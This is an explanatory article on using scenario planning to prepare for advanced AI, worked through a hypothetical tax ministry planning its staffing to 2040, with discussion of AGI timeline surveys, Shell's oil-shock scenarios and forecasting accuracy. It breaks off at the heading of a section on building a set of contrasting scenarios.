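# Scenario planning for long-term transitions to advanced AI

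## What scenario planning is and what advanced AI asks of it

Scenario planning is a way to make long-range decisions when the future is hard to predict. An organisation writes several contrasting accounts of the future, asks how its plans would fare in each, and reworks the plans that succeed in only one. Military analysts, oil companies and governments have used the method since the 1950s. Planners now apply it to advanced AI, meaning systems that could do much or most of the work people do today. Experts disagree by decades about when such systems will arrive.

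### Scenario, forecast, trend extrapolation and plan

A hypothetical tax ministry with 20,000 staff has to decide in 2026 whom to recruit, train and house through 2040. Its staff has shrunk by about 1% a year for a decade. If that rate continues for fourteen more years, the ministry will have 20,000 × 0.99¹⁴, or roughly 17,400 people. This calculation is a trend extrapolation, which projects a measured quantity forward by assuming that its past pattern of change will continue. It accounts for AI only to the extent that software already affected staffing over the last ten years.

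A forecast states how likely an outcome is, or when someone expects it, in a form that others can later score. "There is a 70% chance that the ministry will employ between 14,000 and 19,000 people in 2040" is a forecast. The forecaster may have started from the trend, a model or a hunch. In 2040 anyone can count the staff and check whether the number is in that range.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, written to be compared with others. In one scenario for the ministry, AI systems process nearly all routine returns by 2032 and the staff falls to 8,000. Then, after a run of wrongful penalties, parliament requires a human official to sign every penalty, but the ministry has already let go the people who knew how to check them. In another, AI progress stalls in 2028, officials retire on schedule, and the ministry is 3,000 people short because it stopped recruiting,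 expecting AI to do the work. Neither story is a prediction. A story that needs five independent developments, each with a 70% chance, has only about a 17% chance of coming true as a whole. Comparing the two is useful because they show the same recruitment policy failing for opposite reasons.

The plan is what the ministry decides to do. It might admit 400 trainees a year until 2030, sign office leases for five years instead of twenty, and review both decisions in 2029. Unlike extrapolations, forecasts and scenarios, which describe the world, a plan commits money and people. It can be good even if none of the scenarios behind it comes true.

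Practitioners define "scenario" in different ways. PBL's *Building scenarios for environmental nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), a guide from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, uses the word for desirable futures and the steps towards them as well as for possible futures. IZT's *Methods of future and scenario analysis* lists scenarios based on trend extrapolation as one of its main groups of techniques, alongside formal and narrative ones. Readers can therefore learn little about a document's approach from the label "scenario". For example, three curves marked low, medium and high are often one extrapolation run at three growth rates, which does not provide contrasting futures.

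### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn developed scenario planning in the 1950s while working for the US military at the RAND Corporation. He described possible futures, including nuclear war, in stories written as if by people living in those futures, and called the stories scenarios. One of his most disputed uses of scenarios was to argue that a nuclear war could be won. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute and applied the method to social forecasting and public policy. He and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967.

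Pierre Wack brought scenarios into business at Royal Dutch Shell, where he began the work in 1971, two years before the oil shock. He wanted to change how managers saw the world more than the figures in their budgets. His team first set aside the predetermined elements, the developments expected in every scenario, and built the scenarios from what remained uncertain. Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario work in the 1980s, later co-founded Global Business Network, a consultancy that taught the approach to companies and governments.

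A French school developed separately under Gaston Berger, who founded the Centre d'Études Prospectives and called his approach *la prospective*. He wrote about the future that a society ought to want and used this work to guide public policy. Michel Godet later gave the school a formal toolkit, with matrices that record which variables drive which others and procedures for combining their possible states. Anyone who commissions scenarios for AI today will encounter both the Shell tradition, which relies more on conversation and story, and the French one, which relies more on tables and scoring.

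### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these questions to predictive, explorative and normative modes of thinking. Each type splits in two, in the scheme that FoAM's *scenario methods* reproduces. Applied to the tax ministry, it looks like this:

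| Type | Sub-type | What the ministry would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | How many staff will we have in 2040 if the likeliest developments occur? |
| Predictive | What-if | How many will we have if a 2028 law lets software issue assessments alone? |
| Explorative | External | How could AI, tax law and the labour market develop outside our control? |
| Explorative | Strategic | What could follow if we stop recruiting now? |
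| Normative | Preserving | How can we adjust today's organisation so that every taxpayer can still reach a person? |
| Normative | Transforming | If today's organisation cannot deliver that, what would have to replace it, working back from 2040? |

The first row does not fit well with the definitions above. Börjeson and her colleagues include predictive work because many practitioners use the word "scenario" for it, but they acknowledge that Kahn and Wiener would not have done so. Van Notten (2003) finds that studies commonly mix types, and also classifies scenarios by several other features, such as whether they start from the present or work backwards from a chosen end.

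Planning for advanced AI has to rely mainly on explorative scenarios. A predictive scenario is only as good as the model behind it, and experts dispute the models of advanced AI. Normative scenarios become useful once an organisation knows what it wants to protect, but a route to 2040 that assumes one pace of AI progress can fail if that pace is wrong, so the explorative work has to come first.

### What counts as advanced AI

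Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, adopts a similar definition. Language models largely drafted the review, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. It also lists stricter and looser definitions. One requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another compares systems with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and GPT-5 scores 57% on that scale. Two forecasters with identical views of the technology can give dates for AGI that are years apart because they define it differently.

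Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution, so a highly capable system that sits unused does not qualify. Modellers often define it by something they can measure, such as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth.

A narrower measure of progress toward advanced AI is the task horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a task horizon of five hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Its failures on the other half would matter a good deal to a ministry using it to issue tax penalties.

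### Capability, deployment and societal transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that AI forecasts tend to conflate. A capability exists once some system can perform the task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include that capability. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale.

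Suppose that in 2029 a laboratory has a system that audits company accounts as well as an experienced inspector. A ministry would still have to buy it, connect it to tax records, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The system might go into service in 2033, and staff numbers might not visibly change until 2037, when many inspectors retire and the ministry doesn't replace them. A researcher who predicted "AI auditors by 2029" and an economist who predicted "no effect on audit jobs before 2035" would both have been right.

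The length of these gaps is uncertain. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. These figures measure different gaps, since opening an account is a far smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new power source. Still, software spreads faster than wiring, and Sarma and colleagues add that capable AI might speed up its own deployment. They advise against assuming that the historical lags will hold.

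The stage to watch depends on the decision. A system that can find and exploit flaws in banking software is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security policy has to track what systems can do. Labour and education policy can wait for later evidence, though a ministry that hires people for whole careers cannot wait as long as most.

### What the survey dates mean

The best-known dates in this field come from a survey of AI researchers, and they show how misleading it can be to confuse stages. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do the same for every occupation by 2116.

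Both years, which people often quote as medians, are medians of a pooled forecast rather than the answer of a typical respondent. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each participant's pairs, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

Both dates are forecasts of capability, because both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." This rules out reading the 69 years between them as the time from capability to deployment, as Sarma and colleagues do when they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The two targets are also nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. It may be an effect of wording. Respondents to the occupations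 question first estimated dates for four particular jobs and then for a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of the hard cases. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Wording also affected the answers to another question. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, and their pooled answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability of this happening by fixed years, and their pooled answers reached 50% only after 34 years.

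Researchers who answered the newest round of the survey in December 2024 put the two dates at 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The gap has narrowed to 56 years, but its cause remains unclear.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 data and pooled both questions into one estimate, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has only moderate confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement. He is more confident that the survey shouldn't be reduced to a single year, and the ministry's case supports this. For 2040, the original method gives a chance of between 20% and 50% on the tasks question and between 10% and 20% on the occupations question. That difference is real but much less dramatic than the one between the 50% dates,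 2047 and 2116. On either wording, the chance is large enough that the plan should account for it, but not large enough to base the whole plan on. Deployment would then take further time, which the survey doesn't estimate.

### Why ordinary planning struggles

The respondents disagree widely, which the averages do not show. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts do not agree on the probabilities or even on the model for estimating them. More information does not reliably resolve it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

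Experts are normally judged by whether they have been right before, but AGI has no precedent, so no one has a record of forecasting its arrival. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability happen. For a set of scenarios, calibration also means that their range fits what is known. Forecasters who are well calibrated on questions that resolve within a year or two may not be well calibrated on when AGI will arrive.

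The evidence about advanced AI changes quickly. Four leading AI companies each released a major new model between 17 November and 11 December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of the year. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI, using a less demanding definition than many, fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Survey researchers have trouble keeping up. The answers from December 2024 appeared in print 21 months later. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys its panel of experts and forecasters every month (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

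A ministry cannot change its staff every month. A trainee it hires at 25 in 2027 will be 38 in 2040, with most of a career still ahead. Payment systems, power lines and university courses take years to build, and legislation can take as long. If the ministry had based its recruitment plans in 2020 on the Metaculus forecast for AGI, it would have treated AGI as a problem for its successors. By 2026, the Metaculus forecast would have put AGI well inside the ministry's planning period.

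Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should use forecasts to structure scenarios and should not optimise around any one date. They point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how probable those contingencies are. They also admit that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years and that, if those forecasters are right, events may overtake much of the preparation. They largely assume that investment and progress will continue, and they mention the possibility of a long stagnation but do not develop it. The tax ministry has to plan for that possibility, because turning away trainees in 2027 would leave it short of experienced inspectors in 2040.

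## Choosing the planning horizon and sorting what persists from what may change

### How far ahead to look

The tax ministry's planning horizon, meaning how far ahead its scenarios extend, has to cover both the lead time before a decision takes effect and the years in which the ministry cannot cheaply undo it. A five-year office lease that starts in 2027 needs scenarios that reach 2032. The ministry plans to 2040 because a recruit who joins in 2027 may need three years before she can audit a company alone, and the ministry recovers the cost of training her only if it has work for her for another ten. A payment system that takes four years to build, enters service in 2030 and needs ten more years to recover its cost also requires scenarios that reach 2040. If the ministry tested that system only against scenarios for 2030, it would miss the years in which the system is in use.

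Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that in 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead, the first year in detail and the next five in outline. Managers soon judged six years too short because oil projects take so long, and Shell asked a dozen of its largest companies and business sectors to try looking fifteen years ahead. Later, to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing for an oil shock that came late, the planners modelled delays of 5 and 15 years. Those were the typical times needed to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay off its cost, respectively.

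*AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) uses a much shorter horizon. Its full narratives stop at 2030, four years after publication, and each scenario has only a brief outlook to 2040 because outcomes become "significantly more uncertain" over the longer period. Four years may be enough for a department that is renewing a software contract, but the ministry's 2027 recruit would only just have finished her training by then. Still, the office has some reason to be cautious. It developed its first scenarios in 2023, published them in 2025, and had rewritten every narrative by June 2026.

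The longer the planning horizon, the fewer things planners can assume will last. Suppose an agreement between two countries to share tax data has a 2% chance of collapsing in any given year. The chance that it collapses by 2030 is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. By 2040 it is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%. A planner could reasonably hold the agreement fixed in scenarios for 2030 but would be careless to do so in scenarios for 2040. Planners therefore have to choose the horizon before sorting what persists from what may change. It also makes sense to choose the shortest horizon that covers the decision, and to use different horizons for different decisions.

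### Predetermined elements and the oil shock

Wack defines a predetermined element as an event that has already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. He gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows that the rain has fallen can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days after that, and Benares another two days later. A critical uncertainty is a factor that matters greatly to the decision and could plausibly go very different ways. Wack holds that there are always some predetermined elements, but seldom enough to support a single forecast.

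Shell needed several attempts to separate what would persist from what might change. Its planners in France began by combining two obvious uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether the government would open up the oil market. This produced four scenarios, which gave managers simplistic and conflicting strategies. A second set of scenarios, for the whole company, varied growth, taxes and competing fuels. The figures were sensible, but managers still could not act on them.

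The planners then considered what each oil-producing country would want. Iran could expect its reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, after which a sensible government would prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia had enough oil to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but in most scenarios that would have earned more money than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground was a better investment than cash losing value in a bank. The planners concluded that no exporter had both large reserves and a great need for revenue. Meanwhile, demand was accelerating. For years the importing countries had increased their imports by about one million barrels a day annually, then by about two million, and the planners expected much larger increases by the mid-1970s. Japan's oil demand was growing by some 20% a year.

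Together, these facts meant that supply would tighten and prices would rise steeply during the 1970s. By 1973 the planners treated this as predetermined. They did not know when it would happen, how high prices would go or how governments would react. The 1972 scenarios put the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

The predetermined element in this case was a break in a trend. Shell's managers were used to ever-growing supplies of cheap oil, which could not continue. Because a predetermined element can be a change, listing what has long been stable is a poor substitute for analysing what is predetermined. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* names four places to look: demographic trends, economic action and reaction, the reversal of unsustainable trends, and scheduled events. Shell's case is an example of the third.

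Shell's planners also checked the claim by spelling out what would have to be true for it to be false. They called this the three-miracles scenario. Explorers would have to find enormous reserves in every oil province, when Shell's own staff gave each province a 30% chance. (Even with just three independent provinces, the chance of all three succeeding would be less than 3%.) The producing countries would have to be content to deplete their only valuable resource to suit their customers. And with no spare capacity left anywhere, there would have to be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand. Colleagues can ask a planner who declares something predetermined for a similar list. If the list is short and its conditions are plausible, the element belongs among the uncertainties.

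The story calls for some caution because Wack directed the work and wrote about it twelve years after the embargo, when everyone knew which of his team's conclusions had held up. He does openly acknowledge, though, that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

### Three ways of sorting

The simplest procedure is the importance-uncertainty grid. A planning team lists the factors that might affect its decision, often several dozen, and each member scores every factor for its importance to the decision and its uncertainty over the planning horizon. The team then plots the average scores on two axes. Important factors are candidates for predetermined elements if their uncertainty is low, and for critical uncertainties if it is high. The team drops unimportant factors, along with those it controls, such as the ministry's own recruitment, which belong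 in the plan. The Government Office for Science used the same rule, selecting factors that were both highly important and highly uncertain, and arrived at six: AI capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

The grid's scores reflect how uncertain people feel, so they can be wrong. Most oil executives in 1970 would have wrongly put the supply of crude in the low-uncertainty corner. The grid also treats each factor as independent, but the six UK factors are not, since the office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption.

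To map these connections with Michel Godet's influence-dependence matrix, the team scores how strongly each factor directly influences each of the others, here from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). The example below uses four factors from the tax ministry's case, with invented scores. A factor's row shows what it influences, and its column shows what influences it.

| | AI capability | Public trust | Signature law | Inspector numbers | Total influence |
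|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | – | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Public trust | 0 | – | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Signature law | 0 | 0 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Inspector numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Total dependence | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | |

AI capability has the most influence and depends on nothing else in the table, so it drives the system. The number of inspectors is mostly a result of the other factors. Planners should be able to work it out from them, so it would be a mistake to build scenarios around "many inspectors" and "few inspectors". Public trust and the law requiring a human signature on penalties both influence and depend on other factors. Godet calls such factors relays, and they tend to be unstable because a change in one affects other factors, which may then change it again.

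The next step is to look for indirect influence by multiplying the scores along each two-step path and adding up the products for each starting factor. Public trust has no direct effect on the number of inspectors, but it affects the law (3), which affects the number of inspectors (3), giving a product of 9. AI capability affects the law through trust (2 × 3 = 6) and trust through the number of inspectors (2 × 1 = 2), for a total of 8. The law and the number of inspectors each score 3. Public trust now ranks first, although its direct scores made it look no more influential than the law. This result would give a ministry that had been watching only AI laboratories a reason to follow newspaper stories about wrongful penalties too.

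Godet's full procedure follows increasingly long chains of influence until the ranking settles. In this example the ranking never settles, because trust, law and inspectors form a loop, so it matters less than the path it revealed. The scores are judgements, and a different team might give a 1 where this one gave a 3. The matrix also doesn't measure uncertainty. The number of people who will turn 25 in 2040 would show up as a driver too, though it is about as certain as social facts get. A critical uncertainty is a factor that scores high on both influence in the matrix and uncertainty in the grid.

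Frank Geels, who studies how societies move from one technology to another, sorts by level instead. In an influential 2002 article on how steamships replaced sailing ships, he distinguished niches, regimes and the landscape. Niches are sheltered places where people try out something new before it can compete. A regime is the established way of doing things, including the rules, skills, equipment and interests that support one another. The landscape is the wider setting that nobody in the regime controls, such as demography, war or the state of the economy. Change usually comes when pressure from the landscape unsettles the regime while an alternative from a niche is ready.

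For the ministry, a pilot project in which software audits small restaurants is a niche. The regime consists of the tax code, the inspectors' examination, the staff union, the courts' expectations about evidence and a twenty-year-old computer system. The landscape includes an ageing population and a large public debt. Unlike the grid, Geels's scheme accounts for how the parts of a regime support each other. The inspectors' examination persists because the courts expect qualified witnesses, and the courts expect them because the examination exists. Such an arrangement can last for decades and then collapse quickly once two or three of its parts have gone. Planners should therefore be wary of marking each part of a regime as stable based only on its own history.

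### How well people judge slow change

All of these procedures depend on someone's judgement about whether a thing will last. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence on how good such judgements are. It scores forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997 that could not be fully checked until 2022. Thirteen people took part in the first round and 34 in the second. Participants gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers left out highly implausible cases, such as a nuclear-armed Iceland, because including them would have made everyone's forecasts look more accurate.

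They measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table also includes a measure of discrimination from a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024). This is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where change occurred than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

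| | Nuclear status | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, and how many ended in change within 25 years | 42, of which 5 | 40, of which 9 |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score from always giving the overall frequency of change | 0.078 | 0.128 |
| Discrimination at 5 years, then at 25 | Specialists 0.98, then 0.97; others 0.93, then 0.89 | About 0.86, then about 0.75, for both groups |

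Even among cases chosen because they looked doubtful, "no change in 25 years" was right 88% of the time for nuclear status and 77% of the time for borders. Assuming no change is therefore a fairly good forecast, but a planner who treats borders as predetermined in cases like these will be wrong about one time in four. Averaged over the three time spans, both specialists and other forecasters were more accurate than a formula that repeated how often changes had occurred, even though the formula used frequencies known only in hindsight.

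Specialists on nuclear weapons were almost as good at 25 years as at 5, while specialists on borders were no better than anyone else. With each added year, the error also grew two and a half times as much for borders as for nuclear weapons. In the commentary, Tetlock and colleagues follow the political scientist Daniel Treisman in attributing this difference to how regular the causes are. A country that acquires nuclear weapons needs the technical means and a government that thinks the weapons are worth the cost, and an expert can check for both. Borders move for all sorts of local reasons. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, adds that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss key insights. So slow change is weak evidence that anyone can foresee whether something will change. It is better evidence if someone can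 list the few conditions the change depends on.

Two of the findings are useful for filling in a grid. First, averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, and it helped most at 25 years, which is a good reason to have team members score separately before they discuss their scores. Second, people adjusted too little for longer time spans. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a change within 5 years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should see a 36% chance within 10 years and 67% within 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or higher ended up below the figures this calculation gives. A team that sorts its factors with 2030 in mind and then extends the scenarios to 2040 is likely to make the same mistake.

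Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about their results. The samples were small, the participants were rushed, and the scale had no step between 0 and 10%, so 65% of the answers came out as zero. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the period was fairly calm. The results would also have been different if history had gone slightly differently. The nuclear specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the others did, so one such war before 2022 would have given them the worse score on that question. Unlike planners working on advanced AI, nobody in the study had to judge whether an element would last while a new technology was changing the reasons it lasted.

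### Asking what holds an element in place

The usual argument for persistence starts with the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), noted that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, and took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners already had serviceable buildings and machinery designed around a central steam engine, which drove everything through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor gained them little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and redesigning the factory's layout, preferably on one storey, which was mostly worthwhile when a firm was going to build a new factory anyway.

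The reasons the old factories persisted are a more useful precedent for AI than the forty-year figure. Owners had already invested in the buildings, the equipment was designed to fit together, and few engineers knew how to design the new kind of factory. Cheap and competent AI could greatly ease a shortage of engineers, but it could do little to speed up the replacement of a building that still has twenty years of use in it.

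This suggests three questions about any element that a planner is inclined to call persistent. What keeps it in place? Would a large supply of cheap, skilled cognitive work remove that support within the planning horizon? If so, would changing the element still require consent that someone has not given?

Three things at the ministry have hardly changed in twenty years: its tax software, the power line to its data centre, and the rule that a human official must sign every penalty. The software is old because rewriting millions of lines of code is expensive and risky, but AI makes that kind of work cheaper. In the Government Office for Science's scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, even in the two where progress slows. The power line stays where it is because of land rights, planning permission and several hundred tonnes of steel, which AI can do much less to change. The signature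 rule stays because parliament wants it. AI can't repeal a law, but it can change what legislators and voters want, and it can also make the rule ineffective while it remains in force. In the office's fastest scenario, people still formally sign off on high-level decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. By 2040 the ministry's officials might still sign every penalty without the rule protecting anyone.

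### Will institutions keep AI slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of the supports will hold for a long time. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes stages much like those of Sarma and colleagues, from invention through useful products to adoption, and argues that each has its own speed limit. Where errors can do serious harm, as in medicine or criminal justice, organisations have to learn what a system gets wrong through cautious real-world use, and regulators will require them to. Firms also have to reorganise their work before they see much benefit, as the factory owners did. Releasing a better model doesn't speed up any of this, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to unfold over decades.

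The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI does not need to wait for institutions, since people in cautious professions such as medicine were already using chatbots for their work before anyone had redesigned it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this use is shallow, because a doctor can consult a chatbot without any change to how the hospital is organised.

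A more serious reply is that a sufficiently capable AI system could do the reorganising itself, whereas a dynamo could not redraw a factory's floor plan. The system could map an organisation's procedures, rewrite its software, train its staff and then do the work. If AI systems can take over a remote employee's job as it stands, the organisation may benefit without redesigning anything first. Competition could also speed up adoption. In one of the Government Office for Science's faster scenarios, start-ups built around AI disrupt slower organisations, and other businesses then accept legal risks that they had previously refused. A tax ministry has no competitors, which is one reason to expect it to adopt AI slowly. But the companies it audits have many, so the ministry could end up checking AI-produced accounts with methods designed for human bookkeepers.

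Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be one if companies developed and deployed it soon. Much of the dispute is therefore about when strong AGI will arrive, which planners have to treat as a critical uncertainty anyway. When sorting what persists from what may change, it makes sense to let the speed of adoption depend on capability. Slow adoption is a fair assumption in scenarios where AI stays roughly as capable as a good assistant, but in scenarios with AGI, planners have to make the case for each barrier separately.

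### Could AI make institutions last longer?

AI might preserve old arrangements as well as dissolve them, as Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research organisation Forethought dates to October 2022. Institutions have always drifted, partly because leaders die, successors want different things and subordinates don't fully follow instructions. An institution run by AGI systems could avoid all three problems. It could store exact copies of its original goals, keep many backups, check its decision-makers against those goals, and replace any that had strayed. If no outside rival could overthrow it, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

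William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds further routes by which events this century could have lasting effects, including rulers who do not die of old age and a concentration of power so great that nobody is left to challenge it. These are claims about what would become possible, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not say that lock-in will happen. Their argument depends on AGI systems that reliably keep their assigned goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and on either someone powerful enough to hold off all competitors or a very broad agreement.

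A planner with a fourteen-year horizon doesn't need to consider millions of years, but weaker versions of the mechanism could operate well before 2040. Practice in a tax office changes partly because new inspectors replace old ones and bring different ideas, and because inspectors make exceptions where a rule works badly. If an AI system applies the ministry's 2030 penalty rules to every case, those sources of change largely disappear, and the rules stay the same until someone deliberately revises them. Suppliers can have a similar effect. In one of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, Chinese AI systems set the de facto standards in most regions of the world, and their users depend on them for security.

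So an element can be undecided today and almost impossible to change by 2035. Neither the grid nor the matrix shows this, but planners can also ask whether each critical uncertainty would stay settled once it was settled. If so, the years before it settles deserve more attention than their number suggests. For example, the ministry's choice of AI supplier in 2029 may deserve more thought than its choice in 2036, when it may have no practical alternative.

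### Ten elements sorted for 2040

The table applies the test to the tax ministry. The placements are judgements, and the reasons for them matter more than the labels. "Working assumption" marks elements that will probably last to 2040. Planners hold these constant in the main scenarios, then examine what would happen if they changed. The Government Office for Science recommends much the same exercise for things people expect to continue.

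| Element | What holds it in place | Could AI remove that support by 2040? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of adults | Everyone who will be 25 or over has already been born | No, short of a catastrophe | Predetermined |
| Retirement of today's older inspectors | A 55-year-old will be 69 | No | Predetermined |
| Existing power grid | Long-lived equipment, land rights, local consent | Hardly; AI can speed up design more than construction | Predetermined, but its expansion is uncertain |
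| Location of chip plants | Huge cost, years of building, scarce expertise | Partly | Predetermined to about 2030, then a critical uncertainty |
| The ministry's old tax software | Cost and risk of rewriting it | Yes, probably early | Working assumption to 2030 only |
| Professional licensing | Statute, and professions that defend it | The law, perhaps not; its effect, yes | Working assumption as law, critical uncertainty in effect |
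| Reliance on people for office work | Limits of current AI, cost, legal liability | Yes | Critical uncertainty |
| Wages as a main source of tax | Most people live by working | Yes, if AI replaces many workers | Result of the reliance on people for office work |
| Rivalry between the US and China | Each government's fear of falling behind | AI is more likely to strengthen it | Working assumption |
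| A few firms leading AI development | Cost of computing power, data and talent | Cheaper methods and open models could | Critical uncertainty |

Demography is the safest thing to treat as persistent, and forecasts of it have a decent record. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000, roughly 4% above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. McKinsey regards longer lives as a marginal uncertainty. AI might increase that uncertainty by speeding up medical research, but a cure for heart disease in 2033 would raise the number of pensioners in 2040 without changing the number of 25-year-olds. Migration could make a larger difference to the workforce.

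The entries for chip plants and the grid depend heavily on the planning horizon. The plants that will supply most chips in 2030 already exist or are under construction. By 2040, companies could have built two or three more rounds of plants, possibly in other countries, and a war could have destroyed some. Power lines last longer and often take about a decade to approve and build, so much of the 2040 grid already exists or is planned. How much will be added beyond that is harder to predict, and it matters because a shortage of electricity could hold back the use of AI even if the technology advances quickly.

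The entry on wages is the least comfortable for a tax ministry, because much of the tax it collects comes directly or indirectly from people's pay, and its staffing plans assume this will continue. In one of the UK scenarios, AI displaces so many workers that income tax revenue falls while welfare spending rises. The ministry would then need fewer people to process payrolls and more who can find profits that companies have booked abroad. This change follows from how much office work AI takes over, so planners should describe it as a consequence in each scenario rather than give it its own axis.

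The UK report provides a check on the table. The Government Office for Science lists seven themes that recur in "most or all" of its scenarios: AI capabilities keep increasing, AI could bring widespread benefits, it could cause serious harm, its potential impact on cognitive work is significant, a few firms dominate frontier development, adoption grows unevenly, and global competition continues. Few of these qualify as predetermined elements. The themes on benefits and harm describe a range of outcomes, and the theme on cognitive work leaves open what the ministry most needs to know, which is whether AI will replace its inspectors or help them.

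The table lists market concentration as a critical uncertainty because it does not hold in all five scenarios. In the office's Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier by 2030. Two other themes appear in all five because of how the office set its scales. The lowest capability setting still means AI substantially better than today's, and the most cooperative setting for world politics still includes strategic competition. Both assumptions are reasonable to 2030, but no scenario built on those scales could have contradicted them, so their appearance in all five is not independent evidence that they will hold.

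The finding about uneven adoption is the most useful one for the ministry, as long as the ministry looks at the reasons for it. The ministry can assume that something will slow AI down, but not that the signature law will. The office finds barriers to adoption in every scenario, but the barriers differ. When progress is slow, law, public opposition and unreliable systems hold adoption back. In the fastest scenario, legal and physical obstacles mostly no longer matter, and a shortage of computing power is part of what limits adoption. In another scenario, people remain involved in most tasks until 2030 for social, physical and legal reasons, but the office warns that these reasons may stop applying to more and more occupations over the following decade.

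## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

After sorting its list, the tax ministry still has several critical uncertainties. Four yes-or-no uncertainties make 2⁴, or 16, combinations, and nine make 512. Few managers will read more than five scenarios, so planners have to discard most of the combinations and be able to explain why.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) takes five criteria for a set of scenarios from earlier writers. Each scenario should be plausible, meaning that it could happen, even if it is unlikely. Its parts should be able to occur together. It should bear on the decision and contradict something the organisation expects. The scenarios should also differ from one another in structure. These criteria can conflict, because the combinations that experts find most coherent are often the ones they already expect.

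### Two axes, four scenarios

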